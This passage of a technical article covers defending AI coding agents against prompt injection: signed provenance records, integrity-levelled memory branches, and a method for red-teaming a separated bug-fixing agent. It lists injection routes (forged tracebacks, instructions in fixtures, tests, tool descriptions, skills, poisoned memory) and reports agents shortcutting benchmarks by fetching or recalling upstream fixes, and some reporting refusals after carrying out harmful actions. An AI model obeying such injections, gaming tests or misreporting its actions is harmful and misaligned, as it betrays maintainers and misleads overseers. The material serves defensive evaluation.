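The harness would have to write and sign this record, because a hijacked agent could leave out the issue. The record would show what the agent received, but not which parts affected the patch, so the patch's label would still have to be the join of the labels on everything listed. The record would also be incomplete if a shell command had read files that the harness couldn't observe.

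GitHub's workflows already add a simpler record to what they create. By default, GitHub appends a footer to each pull request they open, containing the workflow's name, a link to the run and usually the number of the issue that triggered it. A reviewer of pull request 433 could follow the footer to issue 412. But the footer is just editable text in the description, the maintainer can turn it off, and it doesn't list anything else the agent read.

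### Memory between runs

An agent's output can also reach later runs without a merge. GitHub lets agents keep files in a folder called cache memory, which originally had no labels. An agent that had read a stranger's issue could save a false note there, and an agent restricted to merged content could later read it.

In the new design, the memory is a Git repository with a branch for each integrity level. A run's minimum level determines which branches it can use:

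| Run's minimum | Reads memory from | Writes memory to |
|---|---|---|
| merged | merged | merged |
| approved | merged, approved | approved |
| unapproved | merged, approved, unapproved | unapproved |
| none | all four levels | none |

If two branches conflict, text from the higher level replaces text from the lower one. This is Biba's integrity rule, although GitHub attributes it to Bell-LaPadula, a model for protecting secrets. The name of each saved memory also includes a fingerprint of the workflow's filtering policy. If the maintainer blocks another user, for example, the fingerprint changes and the agent should no longer load notes it saved under the old policy.

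One weakness of the design is that a note's level comes from the run's minimum and not from what the agent read. An agent whose minimum is "approved" could read a stranger's test fixture from the disk, summarise it and save the summary as approved. The harness could prevent this by tracking the context's label and saving the note at the lower of that label and the run's minimum.

Old memories are another problem. If a saved folder has no branches yet, GitHub imports its files as "merged", although nobody knows whose text influenced them. GitHub expects this to be rare because old and new memories have different names, but a run that finds no memory at its own level will, as a last resort, load any memory whose name begins with "memory-", including the old ones. GitHub plans to remove this fallback in a future major version. Until then, importing the old files at "none" would be safer.

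The fallback can also load a memory that a lower-level run saved. The branches should keep that run's notes separate, but the data that defines the branches is in the same folder as the notes. GitHub lists as a remaining risk that a compromised runner, the machine that executes the job, could tamper with this data. The rules for memory allow the agent to work only with the plain files in the folder, but they describe no mechanism to stop it from changing the branch data. An agent that changed this data might place its own text on the merged branch.

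Agents can also keep notes in a comment on an issue or pull request, and GitHub copies these notes into files before each run. The rules for the notes limit their size and require the job to clean the text, but don't cover integrity levels. A maintainer who uses these notes should give them the lowest integrity level of any run that can write to the comment.

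## Testing a separated coding agent for security and utility

Suppose the maintainer of the date parser has built a separated agent to repair bugs like issue 412. A quarantined model reads each report and sends an editing agent a file number, line numbers and hints of up to 100 characters. Before letting strangers' reports start this agent automatically, the maintainer wants to know whether a report can redirect the agent and how many bugs it still fixes.

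### The guarantee and the channels

Testing starts with a guarantee that a single run could disprove. For issue 412, the guarantee might be that text from outsiders cannot make the agent send data out of the sandbox or change any file except the date parser and its tests. This doesn't cover a patch that puts the year "70" in the wrong century, so the maintainer has to measure that harm separately.

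The guarantee also has to specify what the attacker knows and controls. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the whole design and can revise an attack after each failure, but can't change the model or the code that enforces the policy. This is realistic for a public project, where anyone can usually read the agent's configuration.

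The maintainer then lists every route by which untrusted text could reach the editing agent, with an attack for each.

| Route to the editing agent | Attack to try |
|---|---|
| File and line numbers | A false traceback that names the build configuration |
| Hints | A report that tells the quarantined model to forward a particular sentence |
| Project files | An instruction in a fixture, at the lines the report names |
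| Test output and error messages | A test whose failure message contains an instruction |
| Summaries and saved notes | A false claim of approval, placed where a summary will include it |
| Approval labels | A request that the triage agent apply the label |
| Tool descriptions and skills | An instruction in a third-party tool's description |

Skills, the packaged instructions that an agent loads for particular jobs, are easy to overlook because they seem like part of the agent. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that injections in skills and tool descriptions succeeded more often than injections in the data agents read.

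To find routes missing from the list, the maintainer can plant a different nonsense word in each untrusted source, run some ordinary repairs and search the editing agent's prompts for those words. This finds copied text but misses paraphrases.

### Three agents on the same tasks

The maintainer next runs three agents on the same tasks, with the same model and spending limit. The undefended agent reads the whole report. The fully isolated agent's editing model receives nothing from the report. The third agent is the proposed design. Each agent runs with and without injections.

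Testing the agent without a defense shows whether the attacks work at all. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks tool calls against a list of permissions, none of the attacks on AgentDojo's workspace tasks succeeded even with Progent turned off. In the run they examined, the small model had read the injection and continued with the user's question. Those tasks therefore provide no evidence about Progent's security. They also asked the agent directly to carry out six of the attackers' goals, and it achieved only three, so some attacks would have failed even if the agent had obeyed them.

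The isolated agent shows how many bugs the editing model can fix without any information from the report. With its result, the maintainer can calculate how much of the utility lost to isolation the design recovers:

share recovered = (U_design − U_isolated) / (U_undefended − U_isolated)

In *Twin Agent*, the isolated agent fixed nothing, so all of the design's utility depended on the hints. Jacob and colleagues didn't report results for an isolated agent. Their typed handoff fixed 45.0% of bugs and the undefended agent fixed 68.3%, so the handoff fixed 66% as many. If an isolated agent could have fixed 10% of bugs, the handoff recovered 35.0 / 58.3 = 60% of the utility lost to isolation, slightly less than 66%.

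### Attacks on the parts and on the whole

The maintainer attacks each route in the table separately, then attacks the complete system. Both stages are necessary. *Twin Agent*'s editing agent resisted every malicious hint in a one-step test, but carried out the attacker's action in 11 of 232 full runs.

Switching defences off one at a time shows which ones provide the protection. Cheng and Tsao did this with 649 attacks that had all succeeded against their single agent. None succeeded against the full defence, which split the agent in two and passed information through a fixed form. Two attacks (0.31%) succeeded with only the split, and 92 (14.18%) with only the form. The split clearly provided most of the protection. The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that the form added anything to the split.

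Testers also have to adapt their attacks to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues cite an earlier study of twelve defences that rely on the model or on filters around it. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

The researchers' adapted attack on Progent succeeded in 2.6% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. It disguised the harmful action as a routine step so that Progent's model would permit it, but the researchers suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried this attack only against the defended agent, so the low success rate could reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. Testing it on the undefended agent too would help distinguish the two.

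Ordinary code should inspect the final files and network traffic to decide whether an attack succeeded. The agent's account can be misleading, since some agents in DTap's tests refused a harmful action only after carrying it out.

### What a few hundred runs can show

Twin Agent stopped all the standard injections in 232 runs, but that doesn't mean its true attack success rate is zero. If each run has probability *p* of a successful attack, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p*:

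p = 1 − 0.05^(1/232) ≈ 1.3%

The data therefore can't rule out a rate of about one in 78. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the maintainer would need about 3,000 runs without a success.

When some attacks succeed, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. With observed rate p̂ and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The adapted attack succeeded in 11 of 232 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 8.3% for its success rate. It failed in all 55 reruns of those 11 cases. This supports the view that the original successes were partly random, but it doesn't show that the cases were safe, because the reruns are still consistent with a success rate of up to 5.3%.

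Twin Agent solved 145 tasks and the undefended agent solved 142, a utility lead of 1.3 points. If the two results came from independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −7.5 to +10.1 points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison is more precise. If, for example, Twin Agent alone solved 13 tasks and the undefended agent alone solved 10, the interval would be about −2.8 to +5.3 points, which still includes a small loss in utility.

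These calculations treat each run as an independent draw from the same population of attacks, but the standard injections in the 232 runs had only two goals, and the adapted ones reused 20 optimised hints. An attacker would choose the most effective hint, so the maintainer should report the success rate of the strongest attack as well as the average.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where success rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so some targets were evidently harder than others. But a contributor who can file a hundred issues still has a much better chance of success than one who can file only one.

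### Why published results can't be ranked

Published repair rates are higher for hints than for typed handoffs, but the studies differ in almost everything else, so the gap may not be due to the hints. An early version of the typed handoff, in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), sent only a file number and line numbers.

| Design | Model | Tasks from SWE-bench Lite | Attacker's goal | What the editing agent receives from the report | Bugs fixed without and with the design |
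|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed handoff, early version | Claude Sonnet 4 | 247 | Create one file | File and line numbers | 49.7%, 14.6% |
| Typed handoff, later version | GPT-5.2 | 180 | Create one file | More typed fields and a chosen plan | 68.3%, 45.0% |
| Twin Agent | GPT-5.2 | 232 | Write or delete a file | Hints of up to 100 characters | 61.2%, 62.5% |
| TACIT | MiniMax M2.5 | 300 | None tested | The whole report | 43.3%, 41.7% |

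The first version of the typed handoff preserved 29% of the undefended agent's repairs, and the second preserved 66%. The model, the tasks and the handoff all changed between versions, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. Without a defence, GPT-5.2 fixed 68.3% of the bugs in one study and 61.2% in another, which used a different set of tasks and a different version of the agent. That gap is far larger than the one between Twin Agent and its baseline.

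The studies also differ in which inputs they assume are trusted. Twin Agent and the typed handoff both let the editing agent read the repository, which is where AgentBouncer's tests put malicious scripts. Zero successful attacks in one study therefore doesn't show that the design would stop the attacks in the other. A fair comparison requires running both designs on the same tasks, with the same model and attacks, and with the attacker controlling the same parts of the repository.

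### Remembered and copied fixes

All four rows use old bugs from popular public projects, whose repairs are also public, and this can make a separated agent look better than it is. Suppose the handoff identifies a few lines in Django, a widely used web framework. The editing model doesn't receive the report, but its training data may have included the original repair, and the location may be enough for the model to reproduce it. The undefended agent can also reproduce a memorized repair, but it needs to less often because it has the report. Memorization can therefore narrow the gap between the two agents and hide some of the utility lost through separation. A new bug like issue 412 has no published repair to memorize.

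Twin Agent's isolated agent fixed no bugs, which suggests that the repository alone doesn't prompt this kind of recall. This result doesn't rule out recall once a hint or a line number has identified the bug.

There is good evidence that models have memorised SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) called SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark's best-known subset of 500 human-checked tasks, increasingly contaminated. The Decoder reported that OpenAI found GPT-5.2 and models from two other companies could reproduce some original fixes from memory. Twin Agent's repair rate and that of the later typed handoff were both measured with GPT-5.2.

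OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of SWE-bench Verified, reject some correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier considered the benchmark's error rate relatively low, but now rates it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists a top score of 97.0% as of 1 September 2026. If that run used all 500 tasks with their original tests, the model failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 whose tests reject some correct solutions. Memorization is a likely explanation, since a model that remembers the original patch can match details missing from the issue. The separation studies used SWE-bench Lite, which comes from the same original collection, so flawed tests and memorization probably affect it too.

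In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured recall more directly by giving models a task's identifier and fragments of the issue, but no access to the code. Each model's output showed signs of memorisation, such as the name of the right file, on more than 65% of the tasks, and contained parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

They then disguised the repositories by renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting some code without changing its behaviour. Repair rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The model with the largest drop was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Renaming had the greatest effect of any single disguise. On one Django bug, an agent produced the same patch with and without the disguise, but took 217 actions with it and 37 without.

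To check whether the disguise itself made the work harder, they tried it on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. The repair rate stayed at 17.27%, which supports their explanation, but that is only 19 tasks, too few to rule out a moderate drop.

An agent with a shell can also look up the repair. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, searched the records of three models' runs for attempts to download the upstream solution, find it in the project's Git history or reconstruct it from memory. They had already removed later commits from the local history. The results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 300 tasks in nine programming languages were:

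| Instructions | Network | Tasks solved | Runs that tried a shortcut | Runs solved with help from a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | On | 89.6% | 90.1% | 72.1% |
| Ordinary | Off | 76.9% | 91.0% | 26.3% |
| Work independently | On | 76.9% | 13.8% | 5.7% |
| Work independently | Off | 79.0% | 13.2% | 6.6% |

Shortcuts contributed to 72.1% of runs, but preventing most of them lowered the score by only about 13 points, so the model could have solved most of those tasks without them. The counts are approximate because the same three models also judged the runs. On a sample of the Qwen runs, human reviewers agreed with 82.3% of the models' verdicts on whether a shortcut had succeeded.

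A lookup is also a security problem for a separated agent. If the editing agent uses the file name in a hint to find the upstream discussion, it reads untrusted text, possibly including the report it wasn't supposed to see.

The maintainer can reduce these effects by removing later commits, cutting off the network, telling the agent to work independently and using bugs newer than the model. The maintainer can also disguise the names. If the separated agent then loses much more utility than the undefended agent, its original score probably depended on memory. As of October 2026, no published test of a separated coding agent appears to include this comparison.

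Moving to another public benchmark may help only for a while. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later noted that the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### What pass rates leave out

A patch can pass the tests and still be unacceptable. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review patches that had passed, and they would have declined to merge many of them. A passing patch can also contain a security flaw that the attacker requested, as happened in about half of SWEADV's runs. The maintainer should run the three agents on malicious reports like SWEADV's and count the harmful patches that pass the tests.

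Evaluations should report the number of approvals per task alongside the repair rate, and Narisetty and colleagues include it among their measures. Approvals also affect security results. A test in which the user refuses every malicious request measures the design's best-case security. Repeating the test with a simulated user who approves everything shows how much of the protection depends on the user.

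Cost is easier to compare per repaired bug than per task. Twin Agent costs about twice as much per task as the undefended agent and fixes about as many bugs, so each repair costs about twice as much. A design that costs the same per task as the undefended agent but fixes 45.0% of bugs instead of 68.3% costs about 1.5 times as much per repair. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

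An evaluation should count the agent's refusals separately. A benchmark scores a refusal and a wrong patch the same way, but the maintainer can take over a refused task immediately, whereas a wrong patch takes time to review and may get merged.

### What DTap offers for coding

DTap provides some of the infrastructure for these tests. It simulates more than 50 services that agents use, including GitHub, and can reset them to the same state before each run. Its benchmark has 6,682 tasks in 14 domains, one of which is coding. Some tasks are ordinary, some involve a third party attacking through tools, skills or data, and in others the user is the attacker. Code checks the state of the simulated service to determine whether each attack succeeded.

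In the coding domain, third-party attacks succeeded between 7.9% and 79.3% of the time across eight combinations of model and agent software. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 79.3% of the time with one agent program and 65.3% with another, so the software around a model can considerably affect how often attacks succeed.

The low rates may be misleading because the attacks were developed against a single agent based on GPT-5.1. An attacking agent had up to ten tries to develop each one, and the benchmark replays the successful attacks unchanged against all the other agents. An agent may resist an attack because it is secure or because the attack was tailored to a different agent. None of the eight combinations separates a reading model from an editing model, and the benchmark measures utility only when there is no attack. *Twin Agent* used DTap's customer-management and finance tasks, but not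 its coding tasks.

The attacking agent is probably more useful to the maintainer than the fixed benchmark, because it can revise its attacks against any agent that connects to the platform. It needs a harmful goal and a program that checks whether the goal was achieved. For issue 412, the goal could be a patch that passes the project's tests but adds a function that runs arbitrary commands. The maintainer would have to write a program to recognise such a patch, and run the repair tests alongside each attack to measure utility.
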